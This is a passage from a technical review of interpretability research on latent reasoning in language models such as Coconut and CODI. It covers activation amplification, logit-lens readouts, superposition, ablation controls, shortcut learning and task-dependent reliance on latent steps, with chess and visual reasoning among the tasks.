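A targeted edit that doesn't wreck the computation can still activate a dormant pathway, as an unnatural replacement vector can. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this for edits to a few directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that this can happen even when the edit is no larger than the natural difference between two states. It compares each targeted edit with patching the whole state at the same place. If patching the whole state has almost no effect but editing part of it has a large one, the edit may be working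 through a dormant pathway.

GPT-2 Coconut shows a similar mismatch on ProsQA. In causal tracing, patching all its latent steps restored almost none of the clean output, yet amplifying a dozen directions changed a third of its answers. The two tests aren't exactly comparable because patching uses natural vectors, while amplification produces vectors far outside the natural range. But the results suggest that these directions don't determine the answer at their normal strength.

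The result for the Llama version of Coconut is harder to dismiss. Amplifying its two sensitive directions by a factor of only five changed 50.0% of its ProsQA answers, while amplifying random directions changed none. The sensitive part makes up 2.2% of the vector's length, so this edit moved the vector by only about 9% of its length (4 × 2.2%). Yet erasing the same directions did not reduce the model's accuracy.

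Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model can contain directions able to steer its answers even on a task where it doesn't need its steps. The amplification results support this for Coconut, but they don't show that the steps contribute to Coconut's ProsQA answers in a normal run.

### How latent steps change from one to the next

If a model works through a problem in its latent steps, we might expect each vector to differ from the one before. Aswal and colleagues tested this by using a copy of each vector to predict the next and measuring the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average vector. Copying would score −1 if successive vectors were unrelated but equally spread out around the same average.

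| Model | GPT-2, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | Llama, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.992 | −0.658 | 0.887 | 0.965 |
| CODI | 0.813 | −0.683 | −2.086 | −0.488 |
| Mixed stages | −0.646 | −0.713 | 0.776 | 0.398 |
| Pause tokens | 0.999 | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.432 |

In the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, the latent steps barely change from one to the next on graph questions but do change on arithmetic. This matches the removal tests, in which both models needed their steps only for arithmetic.

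On arithmetic, the number of sensitive directions in GPT-2 CODI also alternates between high and low at successive positions: 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13. This fits the cycle of storage and computation steps that *Scratchpad Thinking* describes.

The exceptions show that a vector can change without being useful. On ProsQA, the latent steps of the mixed-stages GPT-2 model and the Llama version of CODI change a great deal, but the first model loses only about four points without them and the second loses none. Most of the change is the same for every question. In the mixed-stages model, 99.1% of the variation among vectors depends only on the step number and 0.4% only on the question. In the Llama version of CODI, the figures are 89.0% and 6.6%.

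This kind of drift could also explain a result that Chang and colleagues interpret as a structured descent towards the answer. They trained a function to assign a lower "energy" to each successive latent step, and the energy fell at every step in 99.0% of cases. However, the function could do this even if each vector encoded only its step number.

The Llama version of Coconut is an exception in the other direction, since its vectors barely change on arithmetic but it loses 21 points without them. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that the link between how much the vectors change and how much they influence the answer is much less clear in the Llama models than in GPT-2.

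Whether the vectors change from step to step also depends on training. *ProLaViT* (2026) describes an image-reasoning model whose second, third and fourth latent steps became nearly indistinguishable unless training explicitly rewarded differences between them.

Latent steps that repeat one another can still contain information about the question, as long as they differ between questions. In GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA, 68.9% of the variation among latent vectors depends only on the question. But *Latent Thoughts Tuning* reports a Coconut model in which the vectors for 20 different questions converged to nearly the same point after two steps. A model can hardly use such similar vectors to tell questions apart, so it would have to get most of the details from the question itself.

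## Why readable latent states are not proof of use

Many accounts of what latent steps do rest on turning the vectors into words. The usual tool for this is the *logit lens*, which treats a hidden vector as if the model were about to write its next word. The model's output layer has one vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. The dot product of $u_w$ with the hidden vector $h$ gives that token a score, and the scores become probabilities:

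$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h}}$$

The result ranks the whole vocabulary. If "24" comes near the top for one of the vectors in the problem about Walt's walks, the number is readable in that vector.

The lens can show a number that the model can't use, because the rest of the network doesn't read the vector $h$ the way the lens does. Suppose the part of $h$ that makes "24" rank highly is $v$, and later positions take in information from $h$ only through a matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, the lens shows 24 clearly, but nothing later in the network can use it. The lens can also miss a number that the model does use, if the model stores it in a direction that matches no single token. In CODI, the lens reads the hidden state before the small two-layer network turns it into the next input, so what it shows may not match what the model receives.

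Training could also make intermediate results readable in the latent states even if the model doesn't use them. Coconut and CODI are both trained at some point to write out equations, and they could continue to rank the next intermediate result highly even when they no longer need it.

### Searching backwards for a whole solution

The best evidence that latent states are readable comes from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who looked for complete solutions in their GPT-2 models instead of single numbers. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution has three steps, 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They arranged it as a tree with 70 at the top, 30 and 40 below it, and the four numbers from the question at the bottom.

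They then took the ten highest-ranked tokens at every latent position and searched backwards from the answer, checking whether 30 and 40 both appeared before 70, 10 and 3 before 30, and 5 and 8 before 40. The search succeeds only if it finds every number in the right order. It succeeded for Coconut's run on this problem. 3 and 10 ranked just below the top in the first vector, 30 ranked first in the second, 5 and 8 appeared in the fourth, and 40 appeared in the fifth.

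Many problems have more than one valid solution, so the search also covered alternative solutions, with a median of five known solutions per problem. The table gives the share of correctly answered problems on which the search succeeded.

| What the search looks for | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| The original solution, every number in the latent steps | 54% | 5% |
| Any known valid solution, every number in the latent steps | 65% | 8% |
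| Any known valid solution, numbers in the question also count | 93% | 71% |
| Best of five random solutions, numbers in the question also count | 7% | 2% |

CODI's jump from 8% to 71% shows that its vectors rarely rank the question's own numbers highly. It hardly needs to copy them, since it can attend to the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that both models solve these problems by the expected steps rather than by an opaque method of their own. They regard the rates as lower bounds because some failures came from the search. In one problem, the solution needed a 21, and the lens showed 210 and 2100. In another, Coconut seems to have added 36 + 40 + 46 in one step, while the listed solution had 76 as an intermediate result.

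The random baseline is easy to beat, though. The random solutions came from other problems with the same number of steps, so they mostly start from numbers that aren't in the question and end in a different answer. Letting the question's numbers count therefore helps the real solution far more than the random ones. In a two-step problem that states all its starting numbers, the real solution needs only one number from the latent steps. A stricter baseline would use the question's numbers in incorrect calculations, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 in Carmen's problem.

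The search also fails more often on longer problems. For Coconut, the success rate falls from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, and for CODI it falls from 85% to 20%. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer solution has more numbers to miss. But if CODI had an independent 85% chance of showing each intermediate result, the search would still succeed on $0.85^4 \approx 52\%$ of five-step problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpret the decline as a sign that the models can't maintain long chains. The five-step rates cover only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI, but the models answered all of these correctly, so they can evidently reach a correct answer without a readable solution.

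The search also found a valid solution in the latent vectors for 36% of Coconut's wrong answers and 24% of CODI's. All the right numbers were there in the right order, so these can't be near-misses of the lens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the errors to the vectors representing an incorrect solution more strongly. That may well be so, but someone who saw only the correct numbers would have expected the model to answer correctly.

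### Readable numbers without a feedback loop

Random solutions test whether the numbers could appear by luck. They can't test whether latent reasoning put them there. For that, an experimenter needs a model that resembles the original in everything except the mechanism in question, and Aswal and colleagues ran the same readouts on several:

| Control | What it shares with Coconut | What differs |
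|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | Input format, training stages, six extra positions | Learned placeholder vectors replace the feedback loop |
| Mixed stages | Feedback loop, six latent steps | About 30% of training updates come from a different stage |
| Written reasoning | Training on the same task | No training on latent steps, which the experimenters force on it |
| Base model | The readout | No training on the task or on latent steps |

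On arithmetic, they measured the *hit rate*, the share of positions where the decoded tokens match an intermediate result from the reference solution. They reported accuracy alongside it for the models that normally answer after latent steps or placeholders.

| Model | GPT-2, hit rate | GPT-2, accuracy | Llama, hit rate | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
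| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | – | 27.4% | – |
| Base model | 0.4% | – | 30.7% | – |

Hit rate is a poor guide to how well a model reasons. Among the GPT-2 models, the pause-token model has the most readable numbers but the lowest accuracy. Its placeholders are the same for every question, so the numbers must come from what its layers compute at those positions while attending to the question. Among the Llama versions, an untrained model has about as high a hit rate as CODI, and the mixed-stages model is the most accurate of the four but has the least readable vectors.

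The averages slightly understate how well numbers can be read from CODI. In the GPT-2 version, its hit rate at successive positions is 75%, 0.5%, 73%, 0.4%, 71%, 0.5% and 70%. At each of the high positions, the rate is about ten points above the pause-token model's, and CODI's average is lower only because of the near-zero positions in between. The feedback loop, or CODI's training, may therefore make some numbers easier to read, but numbers can be readable without the loop.

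The alternation also does not show that CODI learned a special routine of storing and computing. A GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning also alternates when forced to take latent steps, with hit rates of 52%, 7%, 41% and 10% at the first four positions. Aswal and colleagues leave the cause open, but the model may be carrying over the pattern of written equations, in which numbers and symbols alternate. In their Llama version of CODI, the hit rate peaks at every third position instead of every second.

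The evidence also counts against an *ordered* notepad, because the first vector often matches the first written step but later vectors match their own steps less and less. This evidence is weaker if a model stores a value only at every second position, since its third vector should then hold the second result.

A pause-token control like this shows that numbers can be readable without the loop. It doesn't show that they are unused, because the pause-token model might use the numbers at its own placeholders. Patches that change a stored value and produce the predicted new answer are much better evidence of use, and some CODI models have passed that test.

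### A search pattern without a search loop

Hao and colleagues also used a readout as evidence of a parallel search on ProsQA. They interrupted the latent phase and looked at which categories the model might name next. Aswal and colleagues did this across the whole test set. After $k$ latent steps, they supplied the word "Every" and measured the probability of each category $k$ links above the entity (for $k = 0$, they used the first level). In a search, probability should start spread over several candidates and then concentrate on those that lead to the right answer. The table gives the share of questions on which the most probable candidate led to the right answer.

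| GPT-2 model | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 63.8% | 65.1% | 63.2% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| Pause tokens | 65.1% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
| Mixed stages | 90.7% | 90.7% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| Base model | 81.3% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 57.7% |

Coconut shows the expected rise, and so does the pause-token model, which can't refine its candidates by feeding them back. At the same time, probability becomes less evenly spread over the candidates in both models. On a scale where 1 means an even spread, Coconut falls from 0.47 after one step to 0.14 after four, and the pause-token model falls from 0.51 to 0.13. The Llama versions show the same trends, although Coconut's spread is still 0.27 after four steps, compared with 0.17 for the pause-token model. Only 182 of the 500 puzzles have at least two candidates at the fourth level,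 and only three puzzles do at the sixth.

The mixed-stages model has the loop but shows the opposite trend, at least in GPT-2, so the pattern seems to follow the training schedule more than the loop. Coconut's staged training teaches the model to write the next step of the solution after $k$ latent steps, and on ProsQA that step is a sentence such as "Every terpus is a brimpus". The readout's target is this same sentence, so the readout may measure how well a model retains what it learned in an early stage of training.

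The raw probabilities fit this explanation. After one latent step, the mixed-stages GPT-2, which keeps training on the early stages, assigns the candidates a combined 97% probability, while ordinary Coconut assigns them a share that rounds to zero. Ordinary Coconut's early "spread" over several candidates therefore covers almost none of its probability, and it would be rash to read it as a search frontier.

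### Does one vector hold several candidates?

The search interpretation depends on *superposition*, which here means that a single hidden vector gives real weight to several continuations. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for it in Coconut models by sorting the categories in each ProsQA puzzle into four groups. In their example, Rex is a dax, all daxes are wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. At the first step, "wug" is the correct next category, "zug" is a wrong neighbour, "blicket" is the target, and all other categories form the fourth group.

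Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then applied the logit lens at each position and compared the groups' shares. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category had the largest share at first and the target had the largest share at the end, as one would hope. In a GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the target had the largest share from the start. Removing the latent steps lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 point in each of four Coconut-trained models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers infer that the models find the answer while reading the question and then copy it through the latent steps.

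There may be exceptions. On 17 of 500 test questions, the GPT-2 model was right with its latent steps and wrong without them. On those questions, it gave the target only about a quarter to a third of the probability, so it hadn't settled on the target in advance.

Models trained from random weights, without earlier training on ordinary text, behaved differently. In a two-layer network with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, the correct next category had the largest share at the intermediate steps, but the wrong neighbours also kept a substantial share. This network needed its latent steps, since its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. A theoretical construction for this kind of search also needs only two layers.

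This is the best evidence that latent steps can hold rival candidates, but the result of removing the steps probably makes that evidence look stronger than it is. Accuracy without them was 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between ProsQA's two options. These networks learned to name the first category on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. The number of steps therefore indicates how far along the path to go, and with no steps the network is unlikely to name the category at the end.

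A network that is uncertain whether "wug" or "zug" comes next would also divide its probability between them, without exploring the categories reachable from either. To distinguish uncertainty from exploration, an experimenter could weaken "zug" in the vector and check whether the network gets worse at finding categories that it can reach only through "zug".

How much a network relies on latent steps also depends on its size and shape. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained networks of about 15 million parameters each, with different depths and widths. The widest, with two layers and 768 dimensions, averaged 96.0% accuracy with latent steps and 30.9% without. The narrowest, with twelve layers and 320 dimensions, gained little from them, averaging 72.4% with and 70.0% without. Deeper networks that kept the full 768 dimensions still lost accuracy without latent steps, but on three-step puzzles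 the target appeared early in the eight- and twelve-layer versions, much as in the pretrained models.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining discourages superposition because learning to predict a single next word pushes a model's last layers to narrow to one candidate. They fed Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, equal blends of several word vectors. The spread over possible next words collapsed in its final layers but stayed wide in a copy with random weights. Training on word prediction can't be the full explanation, because small networks that learned written reasoning on the puzzles before learning latent steps still kept rival candidates.

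They also tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and feeds an existing model a probability-weighted blend of word vectors. In QwQ-32B, replacing a blend with its most likely word barely changed the hidden states (the average cosine similarity was 0.996). But the typical blend already put nearly all its weight on one word. The average entropy was 0.18 nats, about that of a 95-to-5 mix of two words, so the result is weaker evidence about what the model can do than it seems.

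### Two readouts of the same steps

Li and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of readout. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions on which the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. At each latent step $t$ they then measured the support for both answers and took the smaller of the two:

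$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\; p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

This superposition score is 0.5 when the answers are evenly split and close to 0 when one dominates. For example, a split of 60 to 40 scores 0.4, and a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.05.

One readout scored "yes" and "no" as endings to the model's usual answer phrase. Its score for competition between the two answers was low at every step, as if the model had settled on one early. The other readout applied a separate probe to the latent vector. Its score was much higher and dropped clearly only at the last step, as if the two answers had competed almost to the end. Li and colleagues conclude that the output favours one answer well before the latent vectors stop encoding the alternative.

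Whether a high score shows that a vector holds both answers depends on the probe, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the probe is a fixed piece of text that turns each vector into next-word probabilities. In the appendix, it is a linear classifier, trained separately at each step to predict which answer a run would end in. If the vector contains nothing the classifier can use to predict the answer, the classifier gives each answer a probability of about 50%, which produces the highest possible score. A high score from the classifier could therefore mean that the vector holds both answers or neither.

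It is also unclear what such a classifier could learn, because Coconut and CODI normally make random choices only when they write the answer, not during the latent phase. Unless Li and colleagues added randomness elsewhere, runs on the same question had identical latent vectors whether they ended in yes or no.

The choice of questions also limits the result, because a model that gives both answers to a question is probably unsure about it. The two readouts might agree on questions where the model always gives the same answer.

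A readout can also fluctuate for no visible benefit. On PrOntoQA, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the probability a Coconut model gave the correct label fell from about 93% before its latent steps to about 60% during them, then recovered. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models almost always gave the same answers to these puzzles without latent steps, so the fall and recovery aren't proof that the model was resolving doubt.

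### Controls for a claim of use

Suppose a researcher reads 30 and then 40 in the latent steps of a new model working on Carmen's puzzles, and proposes that the model adds them to get 70. A random baseline measures how often such numbers appear by chance. It should use wrong combinations of the question's numbers, since numbers from other problems are too easy to rule out.

The next step is to train a matched model without the feedback loop, using the same data and the same number of extra positions. If 30 and 40 are just as readable in that model, the loop doesn't explain why they are readable. The two models should be compared position by position, because an average can hide a pattern like CODI's.

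Even a pattern that only the latent model shows could be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. To test this, the researcher also has to intervene, for example by replacing the representation of 40 with one of 50 and checking whether the answer becomes 80. Better readouts don't remove the need for this step. Aswal and colleagues cite work on the Jacobian lens, a newer method for expressing hidden states in terms of the vocabulary. In that work, the readout suggested a strategy, but interventions on the same directions did not support it.

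## Why reliance on latent steps differs between tasks

Replacing latent steps changes most answers to open-ended arithmetic problems but has much less effect on the other tasks researchers have tried. In the table below, the arithmetic and graph results come from Jin and colleagues, the commonsense result from Li and colleagues, and the MMLU result from Zhang and colleagues. The last two rows cover different kinds of tasks. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to choose chess moves after a few latent steps. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* tested a model that answers questions about small details in pictures.

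| Task | Model | What replaced the latent steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Coconut, GPT-2 | Steps from another question | 93.2% of answers changed |
| Graph reachability (ProsQA) | Coconut, GPT-2 | Noise of matching length | No answers changed |
| Commonsense (CommonsenseQA) | Coconut and CODI, several base models | Zeros, one step at a time | Mostly under 10% of answers changed |
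| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | Coconut, LLaMA 3 8B | Steps from another question | 17.9% of answers changed |
| Chess | Coconut-style, Qwen3-14B | Noise of matching length | Legal moves went from 58% to 60% |
| Visual reasoning | Monet, 7B | One fixed vector at every step | Accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% |

The use of different replacements in the experiments doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows, because noise of matching length changed 87.4% of the arithmetic model's answers.

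Several differences between tasks could affect how much a model relies on latent steps. Some tasks offer a list of options, and some may contain shortcuts. A model may be able to answer some questions in a single pass, and reasoning in steps may not help with others.

### Answer format

A GSM8K answer is a number the model must produce, while a ProsQA answer is one of two given candidates. To test whether this difference matters, Jin and colleagues rewrote the GSM8K problems as choices between two numbers. For the problem about John's lawn, the options might be "A) 300" and "B) 150", and the model would answer with a letter. Where they could, they took the wrong option from a published multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Otherwise they used an intermediate result from the solution or altered the right answer, for example by adding 10 or doubling it. The right answer was A as often as B.

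Jin and colleagues then trained two GPT-2 Coconut models with the same settings, one on each version. Each model first learned to write out its reasoning in its own format, and then took two, four and finally six latent steps. At eight points in training, they replaced all of the model's current latent steps and counted how many answers changed. The table gives the results for the first and last of these points.

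| Replacement | Two options, first | Two options, last | Open, first | Open, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of matching length | 31.6% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| Steps from another question | 33.3% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 93.2% |

Sensitivity fell during training on the two-option version and rose on the open one.

Part of the gap arises because a guess between two options repeats the old answer half the time, while a guessed number almost never does. If a replacement either leaves an answer alone or turns it into a random guess among $k$ options, then:

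$$\text{share of answers disrupted} \approx \frac{\text{flip rate}}{1 - 1/k}$$

With two options, this rough correction doubles the flip rate. After the correction, noise disrupts about 63% of the two-option answers at the first point and 20% at the last, compared with 64% and 87% of the open ones. The two models therefore start out about equally sensitive to noise and move apart as they train. With steps from another question instead of noise, the corrected rates start further apart (67% and 89%) but change in the same directions.

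Unstable wrong answers can't explain the difference either. The open model answered 35.6% of validation questions correctly, and noise changed 87.4% of its test answers. If it was about as accurate on the test questions, noise must have changed nearly two thirds of its right answers, even if it changed every wrong one. In the two-option model, noise changed only 7.8% of the right answers.

Some rise in sensitivity on the open version is unsurprising. At the first point, the model took only two latent steps and wrote out the rest of its solution, while at the last point it had to do all its reasoning in six latent steps. But the two-option model went through the same change and became less sensitive.

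The accuracies show a similar reversal:

| Validation accuracy | Two options | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 86.8% | 35.6% |
| Written reasoning | 82.8% | 44.6% |

Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning in the format where its latent steps had less effect on its answers, and less accurate in the other. An accuracy gain over written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its latent steps.

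Answer options may make latent steps less important because they let a model check an answer instead of calculating it. A model could reject the option 150 because it is too small, or because it looks like a number from halfway through the solution. Training another model on the two options without the question would show how well the answer can be predicted from them.

Format can't fully explain the difference, because some models need latent steps even for two-option questions. When Cui and colleagues removed all the steps from CoLaR, one of the more closely supervised methods, its accuracy on ProsQA fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT lost almost no accuracy on the same questions, although answering without latent steps was equally outside their training.

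### Shortcuts in the training data

A model can also bypass its latent steps if a pattern in the training questions reveals the answer. Zhang and colleagues planted such patterns to test whether Coconut would learn them. They trained LLaMA 3 8B for six passes over the data, during which latent steps gradually replaced the reasoning in explanations written by GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, a model was trained on MMLU questions whose options had been changed so that about 75% of the right answers were C, then tested on balanced questions. Accuracy fell slightly. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on balanced questions.

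Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Coconut training induces a strong shortcut bias, but a much milder habit would produce the same figure. Suppose a model answers normally when it can, and otherwise guesses each letter as often as that letter was right in training. C was right 75% of the time in training, so 75% of the model's guesses are C. Since every letter is equally likely to be wrong on the balanced test, 75% of its wrong guesses will also be C. This is a bias, but it mainly affects questions the model couldn't answer anyway, which would explain why accuracy barely fell.

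The second experiment used HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o wrote a passage for each question that was closely related to the answer but didn't state it. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, a sentence about Trump visiting China comes before a question about who the US president is. They trained one model with passages that pointed to the right answer and another without passages, and then tested both in three ways:

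| Training | Passage points to right answer | No passage | Passage points to wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With passages | Nearly 100% | 13% | Nearly 0% |
| Without passages | Just over 60% | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |

The model trained with passages had apparently learned to name whatever the passage pointed to, and could hardly answer without one. This shortcut did far more damage than the bias towards C because it replaced the model's normal way of answering, while the bias affected answers only when the model was unsure.

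Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latent steps. After the first pass over the data, when the model still reasoned only in writing, about 20% of its wrong answers on misleading passages were the ones the passage suggested. From the second pass on, when it also took latent steps, nearly all of them were. But the second pass also gave the model twice as much practice with the shortcut, and a model trained by almost any method might learn to use a clue that works on every training question. Training another model on the same passages with written reasoning throughout would show whether the latent steps made any difference.

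They also suggest that latent steps capture and amplify shortcut signals. This fits poorly with their view that the steps are placeholders, because steps that carry the shortcut must affect the answer. To test whether the steps carry it, researchers could swap them between two versions of the same question, one with a helpful passage and one with a misleading passage. If the answer changed with the swapped steps, the steps would be part of the shortcut.

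ProsQA probably contains an unintended shortcut. Jin and colleagues trained a GPT-2 to answer the puzzles without any reasoning, and it got 80.2% of 405 puzzles right. They then edited one statement in each puzzle so that the other option became correct. The model switched to the new answer on only 0.3% of the puzzles it had got right, which is hard to explain if it was following the path from the entity to the answer. It may instead have learned to recognise which of the two families of categories the entity belongs to. That would explain why it rarely switched, because editing one statement leaves most of the family in place.

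### Questions that one pass can answer

A model may work through the whole problem in its ordinary layers while it reads the question, in which case it needs neither latent steps nor a shortcut. Each layer can build on the results of the one below, so a deeper network can carry out more operations in a row before it writes anything.

The ProsQA results fit this idea. The paths in the test puzzles have three to six links, and GPT-2 has twelve layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that their pretrained models, which have at least twelve layers, hardly needed latent steps, but their two-layer networks did. The two-layer networks also had no pretraining, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference.

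Two examples from Cui and colleagues show a matching difference in attention. In a ProsQA puzzle, the ten positions that Coconut attended to most while writing each part of its answer were all in the question, excluding one position that always attracts the most attention. In a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, most of the ten were latent steps. Two examples can't establish a general pattern, and a model can attend to a position without depending on it.

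Visual reasoning allows a more controlled test, because an experimenter can choose what the latent steps contain. The models' latent steps are meant to work like mental images. During training, the model sees a picture and learns to produce latent steps that match the encoding of a helper image, often an enlarged crop of the relevant part. Viveiros and colleagues call the encodings of the real helper images *oracle latents*. They suspected that models ignore their latent steps because a crop only repeats what is already in the picture.

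Replacing four existing models' own latent steps with the oracle latents raised accuracy on questions about picture details by at most four points. The researchers then trained two versions of one of these models, LanteRn. One version received the whole picture. The other received it with the relevant region covered, so that only the oracle latents showed what was there.

| Latent steps supplied at test time | Whole picture | Relevant region covered |
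|---|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 79% | 75% |
| Part of an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 79% | 59% |

When the whole picture was visible, the best possible latent steps did no better than zeros, but when the region was covered, they did about 15 points better. The latent steps in this task supplied missing information. An arithmetic question already contains all the information, so latent steps have to supply missing computation instead.

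Their next experiment is closer to arithmetic. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy, and the model must apply the same rotation to a third shape and choose the result from four options. The puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but the model has to work out the rotation, which the helper image shows.

LanteRn scored 86% with oracle latents, 30% with an unrelated helper image, 26% with noise, and 25% with zeros, the rate expected from guessing. A model trained with pause tokens scored 34%, so extra positions alone helped little. LanteRn had learned to use latent steps when they contained a result that it couldn't easily work out from the picture.

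Its own latent steps, however, gave only 33%. They were almost the same for every puzzle, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. When Viveiros and colleagues compared each of them with the oracle latents for all the puzzles, the matching oracle latent was among the ten closest only 2.2% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

A hard task therefore isn't enough to make latent steps useful. The model also has to learn to produce the intermediate result, as Coconut and CODI models seem to do in simple arithmetic. If it can't, replacing its latent steps will change its answers little, and an experimenter may conclude that the task doesn't need them.

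### When reasoning in steps doesn't help

Some questions don't seem to require intermediate results. To answer where to keep a winter coat in July, for example, a model mostly needs to associate coats with closets.

If reasoning in steps doesn't improve the answer, latent steps have little to contribute. The accuracies on ProsQA and CommonsenseQA, where latent steps matter little, fit this. Written reasoning hardly improved Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 on ProsQA, though it greatly improved it on GSM8K, and it made the early three-mode CODI model slightly worse on CommonsenseQA.

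A model that can do without its reasoning, because it gains little from it, may still use reasoning it was trained to produce. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 with written reasoning needed nearly all of its steps on ProsQA, even though written reasoning hardly improves accuracy there. The training method may explain the difference. A model trained on written reasoning has to get every step right, and then has correct intermediate results to use, whereas Coconut's loss doesn't directly constrain the latent steps.

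Latent steps also have some influence on answers to commonsense questions. Chang and colleagues report that editing latent vectors slightly improved accuracy on both commonsense and mathematics tasks.

In visual reasoning, latent steps can also have little effect on a model's answers, even on a task where written reasoning helps. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* replaced all of Monet's latent steps with the same vector at every position and for every question. Accuracy rose by about half a point on the benchmark of picture details and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others. The latent steps also seemed to contain little information about the picture. When Monet had to answer 30 new questions about the same objects from its latent steps alone, it did worse than a model that guessed from the text of the questions. With the picture, Monet answered 76.67% of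 them correctly.

The same paper tested Mirage, another image-reasoning model, on a planning task that involved finding a way around obstacles such as frozen lakes. Replacing Mirage's latent steps with noise lowered its accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.2%, even though planning might be expected to require intermediate steps. Replacing them with values close to zero lowered it to 35.5% because the model began to repeat itself, so that drop looks like another malfunction.

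For comparison, the researchers turned the helper images in Monet's training data into written descriptions and trained a model called CapImagine on them. CapImagine scored 85.9% on the benchmark of picture details, while Monet scored 83.3% and the base model that both started from scored 76.4%. CapImagine's accuracy fell to 22.5% when another language model rewrote its descriptions to lead to a wrong answer.

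This contrast exaggerates the difference between written and latent reasoning, because the rewritten text supported a specific wrong answer and the fixed vector did not support any answer. A closer match would give Monet the latent steps produced for a picture with a different answer. Much of CapImagine's improvement also came from its training rather than from the descriptions. A version trained with a single placeholder in place of each description still scored 82.7%, so the descriptions added about three points.

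### Chess

Chess is a useful test of the answer-format explanation because the model has to write out a move instead of choosing from a list. If open-ended answers were enough to make latent steps matter, replacing the latent steps should change the model's move.

Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B on about 12,000 chess positions. Each position came with a good move and a five-section explanation covering king safety, checks, captures, threats and possible improvements. Kshirsagar then replaced the first two sections with four latent steps, and finally used reinforcement learning to penalise illegal moves and reward strong legal ones. The table shows how often the model chose a legal move in 100 test positions.

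| Latent steps | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector at every step | 48% | 58% |
| Noise of matching length | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Removed, with padding in their place | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the steps with an average vector or noise did not reduce the number of legal moves. In a larger test of 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, removing the steps caused a small but statistically significant loss, while replacing them with the average vector or noise still made no measurable difference. Kshirsagar concludes that training with latent steps improved the network's weights, and that the model doesn't use the content of the steps when it plays. The similarity of the vectors also supports this. Vectors for different boards had a cosine similarity of about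 0.99, so they can have carried little information about the position.

However, the model still wrote the last three sections of the explanation before choosing a move, and could do any reasoning there that the latent steps had left out. Replacing all five sections with latent steps would have been a better test, but training with six latent steps cut the share of legal moves to 19%, and Kshirsagar stopped there.

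Legality is also a coarse measure, because the latent steps may have influenced which move the model chose without affecting how often it chose a legal one. Before reinforcement learning, noise left the share of legal moves at 48% but changed the model's output on 18 of the 100 positions. After reinforcement learning, noise changed the output on nine. Some of these changes may be random, since two evaluations of the final model gave 61% and 58% legal moves.

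The model was also too weak at chess to show what latent steps could do for a strong player. At every stage of training, it found the chess engine's preferred move in only 9% or 10% of positions. Even so, the chess results show that an open-ended answer isn't enough to make a model rely on the content of its latent steps.

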